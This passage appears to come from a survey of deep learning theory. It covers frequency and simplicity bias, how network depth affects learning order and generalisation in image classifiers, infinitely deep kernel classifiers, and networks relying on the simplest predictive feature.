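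The shape of the data also affects which functions count as low-frequency. Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve and made the target oscillate along it. Networks learned fast oscillations more easily when the flower had more petals, because a network can fit labels that change quickly along such a curve with a function that varies slowly across the input space. For example, distance from the centre is a smooth function of position, but on a flower with 20 petals it rises and falls 20 times in one trip around the curve.

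### Learning order and the finished function

A network that learns the simple parts of its target first can still end up with a complicated function, as in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with noisy targets, but that function may keep the simple parts.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested both the order and the survival of what networks learn. They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the true label. Their measure is

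$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L),$$

where I(F;Y) is the information the network's answer gives about the label, and I(F;Y | L) is the information it still adds once the linear classifier's answer is known. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on balanced yes-or-no labels, with equal accuracy on each label, provides 0.28 bits of information. If it always agrees with the linear classifier, the second term is zero, so the linear classifier explains all 0.28 bits.

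On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data, a linear classifier explained almost all of the network's early improvement. In a task separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels when the network first matched its accuracy. A classifier of equal accuracy with randomly placed errors would have explained 31%. The amount explained by the linear classifier then stayed roughly constant, even after the network had fitted every training example.

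Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the process using points in a disc, separated by a sine-shaped boundary, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network's boundary is almost straight at first, then follows the sine curve, and finally bends around individual mislabelled points. The final function is complicated, but it still contains the rule the network learned earlier.

They also followed an 18-layer residual network through training and compared it with CNNs of 2, 4 and 6 layers trained to imitate its final answers. The shallower CNNs explained the early stages, and each stopped explaining further progress in turn, although the stages were less distinct for 4 and 6 layers. This experiment uses depth as a rough measure of complexity. It shows that one deep network passes through functions that shallower networks can approximate, but not whether a deeper network would end up with a simpler function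 than a shallower one.

A network's output between training points depends on its architecture as well as the order of learning. Teney and colleagues trained three-layer networks on some of a photograph's pixels to predict its brightness at any position. ReLU networks tended to fill the gaps with smooth areas, while sine networks with large initial weights filled them with rapidly varying patterns. They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, so their complexity had depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes. Tanh and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had learned.

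### What changes with depth

Studies of depth and frequency disagree partly because they measure different things. Rahaman and colleagues tested how closely trained networks fit a sharp spike. Yang and Salman calculated kernels, and Teney and colleagues examined random functions. In *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, Xu and Zhou (2020) measured the task that remains for a network's later layers.

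| Study | Activation functions | Weight scale | Depth | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahaman and colleagues | ReLU | Weights capped at 10 | Varied at a width of 16 | Better fit to high frequencies |
| Xu and Zhou | Tanh in the five-hidden-layer network | Not varied in the main tests | ResNet-18 and shortened versions; 5 hidden layers; plain networks of 20, 60 and 80 layers | Lower-frequency task for later layers, except in the very deep plain networks |
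| Yang and Salman | ReLU and erf, an S-shaped function like tanh | Variance 2/n for ReLU, 1/n to 5/n for erf | 1 to 128 hidden layers | More complex targets favour greater depth, up to a limit |
| Teney and colleagues | ReLU, GELU, Swish, SELU, tanh, Gaussian and sine | Mostly larger than usual initial weights | Varied in random networks | Little change for ReLU, a slight rise for similar functions, a large rise for the others |

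A spike contains all frequencies equally, so fitting one tests how far up the frequency range a network can reach. Rahaman and colleagues found that adding layers improved the fit considerably. Adding units to each layer helped much less, although they increased the width exponentially and the depth only linearly. Allowing larger weights also helped. The networks were small and had a single input. Because the target required high frequencies, the result shows what deeper networks can learn more easily, but not what they would learn when a smoother function also fits.

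Xu and Zhou seem to have found the opposite. They split a network at a hidden layer and treated that layer's representations as inputs to the remaining layers. To measure the frequency of the remaining task, they averaged each label with those of nearby representations. The task is low-frequency when each class forms a tight cluster, because averaging then barely changes the labels. If the classes alternate along a line, the labels largely cancel out and the task is high-frequency.

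Before training, the task left to the last few layers had higher frequencies in the deeper versions of ResNet-18 than in the shallower ones. During training, it shifted towards lower frequencies faster in the deeper versions, which also reached a given training accuracy in fewer epochs. Successive layers of a fully connected network trained on MNIST showed the same pattern. Xu and Zhou conclude that earlier layers make the task easier for later ones, which then learn it quickly because it is low-frequency.

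The two findings are compatible, because the later layers can compute a low-frequency function while the whole network computes a high-frequency one. Take the wave cos(16πx), which completes eight cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. A layer with two ReLU units can fold this interval in half by computing

$$t = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12).$$

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The wave looks the same in both halves, so cos(16πx) = cos(8πt), and the rest of the network only has to produce four cycles. Two more folds reduce this to one cycle. Each fold halves the frequency that the remaining layers have to produce and doubles the number of oscillations the full network can produce.

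Very deep plain networks did not follow Xu and Zhou's pattern. Among networks with 20, 60 and 80 layers trained on MNIST, the deeper ones learned more slowly, and their last layers had higher-frequency tasks to learn. Xu and Zhou attribute this to vanishing gradients. With residual connections, the networks trained at almost the same speed, and depth had almost no effect on the frequency of those tasks.

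In random networks, the effect of depth on frequency depends on the activation function. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions whatever their depth or weight scale, but that depth and large weights sharply increased the frequencies in tanh, Gaussian and sine networks. Multiplying internal signals raised frequencies even with ReLU, and residual connections kept them low with every activation function tested.

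Teney and colleagues' statement that depth adds complexity to tanh networks applies mainly to weights larger than their ordinary scale. At that scale, the weights in a network of constant width n have variance 1/n, and the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so χ₁ can't exceed 1 and the network isn't chaotic. This dependence on weight size agrees with the earlier results on order and chaos.

### A random network and its training can point in opposite directions

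Yang and Salman compare two kernels. The first describes a random network's initial function and also training in the last layer alone. The second, the neural tangent kernel, describes training in all layers. They measure the share of each kernel's total variance that belongs to functions of degree k. The share for a higher degree can be large even if each eigenvalue is small, because there are many functions of that degree. With 128 bits, there are 8,128 products of two bits but only one constant function.

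The numbers in the table below are calculated from the paper's formulas for wide ReLU networks with many inputs, no offsets and weight variance 2/n, not taken from the paper itself. Linear functions make up the rest of each kernel.

| Hidden layers | Initial function: constant | Initial function: degree 2 or higher | Training all layers: constant | Training all layers: degree 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
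| 1 | 32% | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 3 | 60% | 19% | 27% | 51% |
| 10 | 87% | 9% | 32% | 62% |
| 20 | 95% | 4% | 31% | 66% |

Depth makes the initial function almost constant. In the training kernel, the constant function's share of the variance levels off at about a third, while variance moves from linear functions to more complex ones. The constant is still the quickest function to learn, because the remaining variance is spread over a huge number of functions. But a deep network that starts out nearly constant can be better suited to learning complex functions than a shallow one.

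This complicates the kernel explanation of the single-image experiment. For an image at right angles to the 7, the constant's share is also the fraction of the 7 that training adds to the output. At 20 layers, that fraction is 0.95 if only the last layer trains, as calculated earlier, but 0.31 if every layer trains. A fixed kernel with every layer training therefore doesn't predict a clean 7 for every input. The prediction would be closer if the last layers did most of the learning, which is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers of deep networks changed less.

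Yang and Salman tested their calculations by training ReLU networks to compute polynomials of different degrees. The best depth increased with the degree, and networks deeper than that did worse. The pattern was hard to see at higher degrees because the error was large at every depth. They also found a best depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training all layers generally worked better than training only the last one, which did meaningfully better only when the target was a constant function. They describe the variance share as a rough guide because it had no precise relationship with the error on new data.

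### Frequency in image classifiers

A good image classifier needs both low and high frequencies, because its output should barely change between two pictures of cats but has to change somewhere between a cat and a lorry. Averaging over all frequencies would hide this difference.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one image into another and recorded how the network's predicted probabilities changed. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 pairs from the same class and 9,000 from different classes. As training went on, the predictions became smoother between images of the same class and changed more sharply between images of different classes. Of the six models they compared, the more accurate ones had a larger difference between same-class and different-class pairs.

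The same pattern appeared when accuracy improved through longer training, more training images, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or self-distillation (training a network on the predictions of another with the same architecture). These changes tended to raise the function's frequency overall but lower it near examples of each class, so greater accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't come from making the function smoother everywhere.

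Among ten models compared on ImageNet, the more accurate ones again tended to separate the two kinds of path more clearly. Many models also had higher frequencies within classes whose images were more varied. A smooth function may be too simple for a class whose objects look very different, even though they share a label.

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made the certainty of the training labels rise and fall as a wave over the space of images. Networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 epochs. Larger networks learned a given fast wave more readily. Networks most easily learned waves whose direction in image space corresponded to the low spatial frequencies common in photographs, so the spatial frequencies in the data affect which functions a network learns easily.

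These experiments don't isolate the effect of depth. The larger and smaller networks differed in width, and the six CIFAR-10 models differed in more than their number of layers. A direct test would train otherwise similar classifiers of different depths to the same training accuracy, then compare their predictions along the same paths between images.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) continues the study of the order in which networks learn. It builds on work including Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments and studies of simplicity bias in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The optimiser also matters, because the eigenvalue calculation assumes gradient descent. An optimiser like the simplified Muon in Dragutinović and colleagues' toy task could weaken the link between low frequency and early learning, even at the same depth.

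## Does adding depth eventually harm image classifiers?

Adding layers can eventually harm an image classifier. In experiments on convolutional networks that already fitted their training images almost perfectly, adding layers first lowered the error on new images and then raised it. But on the much larger ImageNet dataset, residual networks kept improving up to 152 layers. When a deeper network classifies worse, its output may have moved towards a constant, or it may change too much in response to small differences between images.

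### Test loss that falls and then rises

*Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?* (Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler, 2020) trained ResNets, CNNs built from residual blocks, with up to 50 layers. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler, 2021) extended the range to 100 layers. Each network had four stages, and each stage after the first halved the height and width of the image and doubled the number of channels. The network's width was the number of channels in the first stage.

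The networks trained for 500 epochs on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images (25,000), with random crops and flips. The loss was mean squared error, and the results are averages over three runs. At widths 16, 32 and 64, the networks reached near-zero training loss, so the deeper ones weren't failing to train.

At all three widths, the test loss (the loss on new images) fell until a critical depth and then rose. Narrower networks needed more layers to show the rise. At width 16, the test loss had levelled off but not yet risen by 50 layers. Widening the networks, by contrast, continued to reduce test error even after they fitted the training data.

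At width 8, the networks hadn't reached zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss levelled off without clearly rising. That fits the idea that extra depth becomes harmful once training loss reaches zero.

To go from 30 to 100 layers, Nichani and colleagues added all 35 new blocks to the third stage, where the image measures only 8 × 8. A block there has 16 times as many weights as a block in the first stage, and its 3 × 3 filters reach four original pixels to each side instead of one. In a comparison at width 32, with one run per network, adding blocks to the third stage gave worse results than adding them to the first. The critical depth therefore probably depends on where the layers are added as well as how many there are.

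Larger filters also raised the test loss in ResNets with 10 and 18 layers. In the single-image experiment, larger filters pushed CNNs towards a constant output, so depth and filter size have related effects in both settings. But the classifier experiment measured only errors, not whether the outputs became more alike.

Nichani and colleagues saw a sharper decline in CNNs with batch normalisation but no residual connections or downsampling stages. They trained the networks on two, five or ten classes from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Beyond a critical depth, accuracy on new images fell towards, and sometimes below, that of a wide fully connected network. The critical depth seemed to increase with the number of classes, so the researchers recommend shallow, wide CNNs for problems with few classes.

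### The same curve without gradient descent

Deep and shallow networks differ in how easily they train, so test loss could rise with depth because of the training procedure. To rule this out, Nichani and colleagues used the convolutional neural tangent kernel, which gives the predictions of an infinitely wide CNN directly. This calculation fits every training example exactly at any depth and involves no random starting weights, batch normalisation or learning rate.

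They trained it on 250 photographs of planes and 250 of trucks. As depth increased, the test loss again fell and then rose, while accuracy rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared with two, five and ten classes, and with kernels that averaged over the image before classifying it. These datasets were tiny because the calculation is slow. At depth 500, it took about two days on one graphics processor for 500 training and 500 test images.

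### How depth can have a best value

A linear CNN makes it possible to follow the change in the kernel step by step. For infinitely wide linear CNNs, the similarity of two images x and x′ is

$$K_D(x,x') = x^\top \Theta_D\, x',$$

where D is the depth and Θ_D is a matrix. Each entry of Θ_D determines how much brightness at one pixel counts as similar to brightness at another.

Suppose the network ends by averaging each channel over the whole image. At depth 0, every entry of Θ is 1, so only the images' total brightness matters. For a row of pixels and filters three pixels wide, each added layer replaces an entry by the sum of itself and its neighbours along the same diagonal:

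$$\Theta_D[i,j] \propto \Theta_{D-1}[i-1,j-1]+\Theta_{D-1}[i,j]+\Theta_{D-1}[i+1,j+1].$$

Entries outside the image count as zero. With two pixels, each diagonal entry becomes 1 + 1 = 2 after one layer, while the entry linking the two pixels stays at 1. Each layer therefore halves the linking entry relative to the diagonal, so after D layers it is 2^(−D) times as large.

Now train this network on the image (1, 0) with target 1. The kernel solution gives the two pixels weights of 1 and 2^(−D), so the network applies part of what it learned about the first pixel to the second. If the true weights are 1 and 0.25, these are its errors on the image (0, 1):

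| Depth | Learned weight of the second pixel | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.062 |

As depth increases, the network's bias shifts from treating both pixels as equally important at depth 0 to treating them as unrelated at great depth. The best depth is the one where this bias matches how the pixels are related in the target.

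Nichani and colleagues generalise this by splitting the expected test error into variance, which is caused by noise in the training labels, and bias, which would remain without that noise. Moving Θ towards ββᵀ, where β holds the true weights, lowers the bias. The variance is lowest when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which records how pixels vary together. So the depth with the lowest bias may not have the lowest variance.

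A test of the prediction about bias used 100 MNIST images of zeros and ones, fitting the model to 10 at a time and averaging over 20 trials. As depth increased, the loss on all 100 images fell and then rose, and it was lowest near the depth where Θ_D was best aligned with β.

At infinite depth, Θ is diagonal, so the kernel compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other image. It gives more weight to the middle of the image than to its edges. In a 28 × 28 image, a corner pixel gets about 1% of the weight of a central one. A fully connected linear network also compares images pixel by pixel, but with equal weights. This similarity is consistent with the plain CNNs' accuracy approaching that of a fully connected network.

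One weakness of the model as an explanation of the ResNet results is that depth changes the linear kernel only through the image border. With wrap-around padding, Θ stays the same at every depth, yet the nonlinear kernel still had a U-shaped test loss, so something other than the border must contribute.

The pace of the change is also a problem. The recursion implies that the link between adjacent pixels eventually halves only about once every 2,400 layers in an image 28 pixels wide. In an image 8 pixels wide, it halves about once every 63 layers, which is closer to the range of the ResNet experiment. But those networks had ReLUs, residual connections and limited width, so the linear model can't predict their critical depth.

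### A task that deep linear CNNs fail

Nichani and colleagues also constructed a task that a network will fail if it acts like a fully connected network. The training set has two 6 × 6 colour images, one with a blue pixel in the top left corner and one with a red pixel there. The network must classify 200 images in which the coloured pixel is somewhere in the lower right quarter.

A linear CNN with 5 layers got every test image right, because it had learned to tell blue from red wherever the pixel was. Linear CNNs with 20 or more layers also fitted both training images, but their accuracy on the test images was about 50%, the same as guessing.

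The deeper networks had moved towards the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights in the linear map that the whole network computes. That solution gives weight only to the top left pixel, because no other pixel differed from the background in training. It therefore has no useful information for classifying the test images.

In linear CNNs, the shift away from copying in the single-image experiment and the failure on the blue and red pixels reflect the same tendency. When the researchers trained linear CNNs to reproduce one image, the norm of the learned map fell with depth to about that of the smallest-norm solution. With one training image, that solution is the rank-one map described earlier, which returns the training image at varying brightness. The researchers leave open whether nonlinear CNNs approach the function that a fully connected network would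 learn.

### Three kinds of infinitely deep classifier

In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) worked out what infinitely wide and deep fully connected networks without offsets compute when classifying inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The result depends on the activation function φ, in particular its average value and slope over standard Gaussian inputs.

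| Activation function | Infinitely deep classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average value not zero | Majority vote, in all the cases analysed so far | ReLU |
| Average value and slope both zero | Label of the nearest training example | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| Average value zero, slope not zero | Vote in which nearer examples count more | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |

A majority vote gives every new image the label that is more common in the training set, so it is a constant function everywhere except on the training images. For ReLU networks, the kernel between any two different images approaches a quarter of the kernel between an image and itself. Solving the kernel equations with n training labels yⱼ then gives the same output for every new image:

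$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_j y_j}{n+3}.$$

With six planes labelled +1 and four trucks labelled −1, the output is 2/13 ≈ 0.15, so the network classifies every new image as a plane. It still classifies all ten training images correctly, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. With a single training image and a picture as the target, the same formula gives the target at a quarter strength. The kernel version of the single-image experiment gave 0.31 at 20 layers, so in this theory more depth makes the 7 fainter instead of completing it.

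The nearest-neighbour classifier behaves in the opposite way. With φ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, each layer squares the similarity between two inputs. If one training image has a similarity of 0.9 to a new image and another has 0.8, then after five layers the first has (0.9/0.8)³² ≈ 43 times as much influence as the second, and after ten layers the second has practically none. The raw output shrinks towards zero for new images, but its sign still gives the nearest image's label.

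The weighted vote comes from activation functions that push similar inputs apart but only slowly reduce the similarity between dissimilar ones. For the cubic in the table, each layer roughly doubles the gap between a similarity and 1 while the gap is small. Once the similarity is small, each layer halves it. A training image with a gap of 0.001 needs about seven more doublings than one with a gap of 0.1, so its similarity is halved about seven fewer times and it ends up with roughly 100 times the weight. Since the gap is proportional to the squared distance, each training image's vote is proportional to one over its squared distance from the new image.

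In d dimensions, each training example's vote should be inversely proportional to the d-th power of its distance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the classifier's error rate then approaches the lowest possible as the number of training examples grows. They present this as a benefit of great depth for classification, in contrast to regression, where the network has to output the right number and not just the right sign.

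The result is still far from a practical method for building image classifiers. The researchers cite evidence that such voting rules improve only logarithmically with more data. Their formula for the activation function also contains a linear term with coefficient 2^(−d/4), which is about 10⁻⁵⁹ for 784 dimensions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, a term that small would disappear, leaving only the function that produces nearest-neighbour classification.

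### Fitting the data and learning from it

At finite depth, the test loss on CIFAR-10 depends on how quickly the remaining differences between images disappear. A majority vote can't explain the loss by itself, because the ten classes are equally common and the vote is a tie.

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how depth affects trainability and generalisation in very wide networks. They measured trainability by the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training data divided by the smallest. This ratio determines how much longer the network takes to fit the hardest pattern than the easiest. They measured generalisation by the average prediction for new images, after shifting the training labels to have mean zero. The table gives their results for fully connected networks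 as depth grows.

| | Ordered (inputs merge) | Boundary | Chaotic (inputs separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number with m training images | Grows exponentially | Approaches (m + 2)/2 | Approaches 1 |
| Average prediction for new images | Keeps its size | Shrinks in proportion to 1/depth | Shrinks exponentially |

Very deep ordered networks take too long to train, although what they learn would still apply to new images. Chaotic networks fit every pattern equally fast but learn almost nothing that applies to new images. Xiao and colleagues compare them to hash functions, which give unrelated outputs for nearly identical inputs.

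CNNs that average over d positions before classifying do better on new images. At the boundary, their predictions shrink like d/depth, so averaging over 64 positions could let a network be roughly 64 times as deep before its predictions became equally small. But averaging also makes the condition number about d times as large, which slows training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that very deep, wide networks necessarily generalise poorly if they are well conditioned.

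This explains why test performance should eventually decline in some networks, but not why it improves first or at what depth the decline begins. The theory also implies that the largest usable learning rate depends on depth, and that at the boundary this rate falls in proportion to 1/depth. The ResNet experiment used the same initial rate of 0.1 for every network. Batch normalisation and residual connections make those networks less sensitive to depth, so the fixed rate may not matter, but the experiment didn't test other rates.

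*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) cites a result that the kernel varies greatly with the random starting weights when a network is deep relative to its width. The paper also says that researchers still don't fully understand how depth affects generalisation, even in infinitely wide networks.

### Classifiers that gained from depth

The best-known evidence in favour of depth comes from the original ResNet paper. Fleuret reproduces its ImageNet results in a course handout, *Benefits of depth*. The error here is the share of validation images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

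| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| 34 layers, no residual connections | 28.54% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.52% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 21.75% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.43% |

Adding layers kept lowering the error, but by less each time. Going from 50 to 101 layers lowered it by 1.10 percentage points, and adding another 51 lowered it by only 0.32. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) describes the same problem at greater depths, where each further fraction of a percent in accuracy requires nearly doubling the number of layers. Its wider, shallower networks did far better than thin, very deep ones.

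EfficientNet, a later family of image classifiers, also improved with depth, although its designers increased width and image resolution at the same time. Nichani and colleagues reply that neither the ResNet nor the EfficientNet results come from networks with near-zero training loss. Another layer can help reduce a network's errors on its training images, but once there are none left, it can only change which of the many perfect fits training produces.

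This reply is plausible, and the results from the width-8 networks support it. Nichani and colleagues also cite a study in which depth lowered bias by more than it raised variance, so the total error fell. They adapted their training recipe from that study, but it didn't focus on networks that fit all their data.

But perfect fitting doesn't always separate the networks that extra depth harms from those it doesn't. With ten classes and a width of 16, the plain CNNs lost accuracy with depth although they had only just reached a perfect fit, if they reached one at all. Other networks fit their training data and don't get worse with depth, like the very deep CNNs with centred initial filters described earlier, so a network's design also affects whether extra depth does harm.

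The best depth also depends on width. *Conflicting Bundles* maps the test accuracy of 176 fully connected networks on MNIST and finds that the best trainable ones balance depth and width. Shallow networks can in principle approximate any continuous function, and it is still an open question why deeper ones often perform better in practice. *On the Role of Depth in Deep Learning* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, sets out to explain this.

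### Worse is not the same as more constant

A rising test loss doesn't reveal what a network's outputs look like. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and compare three networks on new images:

| Outputs on new images | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | No better than guessing |
| +1 or −1, correct three times out of four | 1 | 75% |
| +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 50% |

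The first two networks have the same loss, although the first ignores its input and the second makes useful distinctions. The third has the highest loss, and its outputs vary as much as the second's. If a network's loss rises above 1 here, its outputs can't all be close to 0, the best constant guess. Measuring accuracy as well would distinguish the first network from the second, but not from the third.

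The accuracy of the plain CNNs is evidence against a nearly constant output, at least over the depths tested. It approached that of a fully connected network, which classifies photographs poorly but still responds to what is in them. The failure on the blue and red pixels is different because the smallest-norm solution gives every test image the same output. The deeper linear CNNs therefore did become less responsive to the images they had to classify, although they would still respond to a coloured pixel in the top left corner.

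Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that when a network has more parameters than the data require, its outputs first gather into clusters, which helps generalisation. They argue that adding more layers then eventually makes the network map even very different inputs to the same output, with zero loss.

Their derivation is for linear networks and uses a procedure without labels or gradient descent. In that setting, mapping every input to one point can be a perfect solution. A classifier trained to distinguish planes from trucks can't reach zero loss that way, but its representations can still collapse within each class, with all the planes near one point and all the trucks near another. This pattern, called neural collapse, preserves the distinction between the classes, which a constant output would lose.

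## When does a preference for simple functions help or hurt generalisation?

A preference for simple functions helps generalisation when the rule behind the data is simple in the same sense, and hurts when the rule is complicated or the data also contain a simpler but less reliable pattern. The bias of ReLU networks seems to suit image classification well, but on some artificial datasets it has led networks to ignore features that predict the label perfectly. Most of the experiments on this question did not vary depth, so they tested simplicity bias in general rather than the effect of depth.

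### Matching the bias to the task

No bias can help on every possible task. Suppose a learner knows the binary labels of six of the eight three-bit strings. The other two labels can be filled in four ways, all consistent with the training data. If the four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two labels right on average, whatever its bias.

Suppose the six known labels all equal the first bit. A learner that prefers short rules will also label the other two strings by their first bit, and it will get both right if the true rule is "copy the first bit". The preference helps only if such rules occur more often than chance would suggest. The earlier experiments with tanh networks are consistent with this, since a stronger prior for simple functions improved results on simple targets but not on very complex ones.

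In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned the activation function to find the bias that suits each task. Each function is a piecewise linear curve with about 50 adjustable points, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the curve held fixed. An outer loop adjusts the curve to lower the error on held-out examples, then repeats the inner loop with new weights and a new split of the data.

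Total variation measures the complexity of a trained network by adding up the sizes of all the rises and falls in its output as one training input is blended into another. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again has a total variation of 3.

For image classification, the search found little improvement over ReLU. The tests used three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The search ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU, when it started from ReLU, and found wave-like functions that did about as well when it started from zero. ReLU's bias therefore seems close to a good choice for these datasets, at least in this architecture.

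The same images gave a different result when the network had to output the class as a single number, rounded to the nearest class. Networks with learned activation functions were clearly more accurate than those with ReLU, and accuracy rose with complexity. A likely reason is that a single output has to jump between unrelated digits. If the output for an untidy 3 lies 30% of the way from 3 to 8, it is 4.5, which rounds to the wrong digit. A classifier with a separate score for each digit could still classify it as a 3.

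Tables of data pose a similar problem, because a small change in a column such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ordinary ReLU networks did quite well on some.

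Like parity, modular addition (for example, (a + b) mod 27) is simple by description length but complex by sensitivity, because changing either number alone always changes the answer. ReLU networks can fit the training examples long before they get new ones right, a delay known as grokking. Replacing ReLU with a learned, wave-like activation function almost removed the delay and made training about ten times faster. A single activation function learned for 22 algorithmic tasks together had an average score of 61.5% relative to the best result on each task, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

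Complexity is unlikely to explain all of these gains. The search tuned the activation function to each dataset, which could help for reasons unrelated to complexity. In the version of SVHN with a single numerical output, learned activation functions and ReLU also gave different accuracies at the same total variation. Teney and colleagues varied depth on the tabular data, from one to four hidden layers, and found that learned functions often needed fewer layers than ReLU. But they compared accuracy, so the results don't show whether depth made the networks simpler.

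### Ignoring a perfect predictor

A bias towards simplicity can also hurt when several features predict the label and the simplest one is unreliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues built two-class datasets to test this. In a linear feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the line. A 3-slab feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, and a 5-slab feature has five regions. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to separate the classes, which is four for a 5-slab feature.

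The main dataset combines one linear feature with 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but breaks its link with the label. They scored the outputs by AUC, which is 1 if the outputs separate the classes perfectly and about 0.5 if they are uninformative.

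| Data | AUC with the simplest feature scrambled | AUC with all the others scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 linear feature, 49 5-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 linear feature, 249 5-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1 5-slab, 249 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These networks had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and used only the simplest feature, even when 249 others were available. In a smaller network, scrambling the slab features also left the distribution of outputs essentially unchanged, so the network's confidence didn't depend on whether those features agreed with the linear one. The networks were able to learn slabs, because without the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy.

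The image version of the test places a digit above a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a lorry. Four standard image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs that the networks did not use were almost as informative as the digits.

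Ignoring the photograph doesn't hurt the network's accuracy as long as the digit still matches the label, but it makes the network easy to fool. The researchers computed a single small change that would alter DenseNet-121's answers when added to many different images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit's pixels.

Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In a noisy version of the dataset, the linear feature falls between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of the examples, whatever the label. A network that relies on this feature alone can only guess on those examples, so its accuracy can't exceed about 95%. The other 49 features are 7-slabs that still predict the label perfectly.

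| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, slabs scrambled | Test accuracy, linear feature scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 49.8% |

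These are the best results from a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight penalties. Without the linear feature, the same architectures reached 100% test accuracy, so adding a useful but imperfect feature lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. The networks also fitted most of the ambiguous training examples, but in a way that didn't generalise to new ones.

A second hidden layer made no consistent difference. Networks with one hidden layer already relied entirely on the simplest feature, so this test couldn't have shown the bias getting stronger with depth. The four image classifiers differ in depth, but also in many other ways, and all four behaved alike.

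A simplified dataset helps explain the preference. The linear feature x₁ equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The 3-slab feature x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. At the start of training, the push on a linear unit's weights is proportional to the average of the label times each feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1-1}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 0.$$

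Training therefore doesn't push the weights towards the slab feature, although that feature determines the label. With a ReLU unit there is some push, but its size depends on the weight the unit already gives the slab feature, which starts out tiny. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the linear feature become larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. By then the network makes almost no errors, so relying more on the slab feature would reduce the error very little.

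The preference for the simplest feature persisted with different optimisers and other standard activation functions. The learned activation functions described earlier had more effect. Teney and colleagues trained fully connected networks on ten-class collages of digits and photographs. With ReLU, accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph matched the label. An activation function learned for the photographs raised this accuracy, but after enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

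### Relying on a few directions

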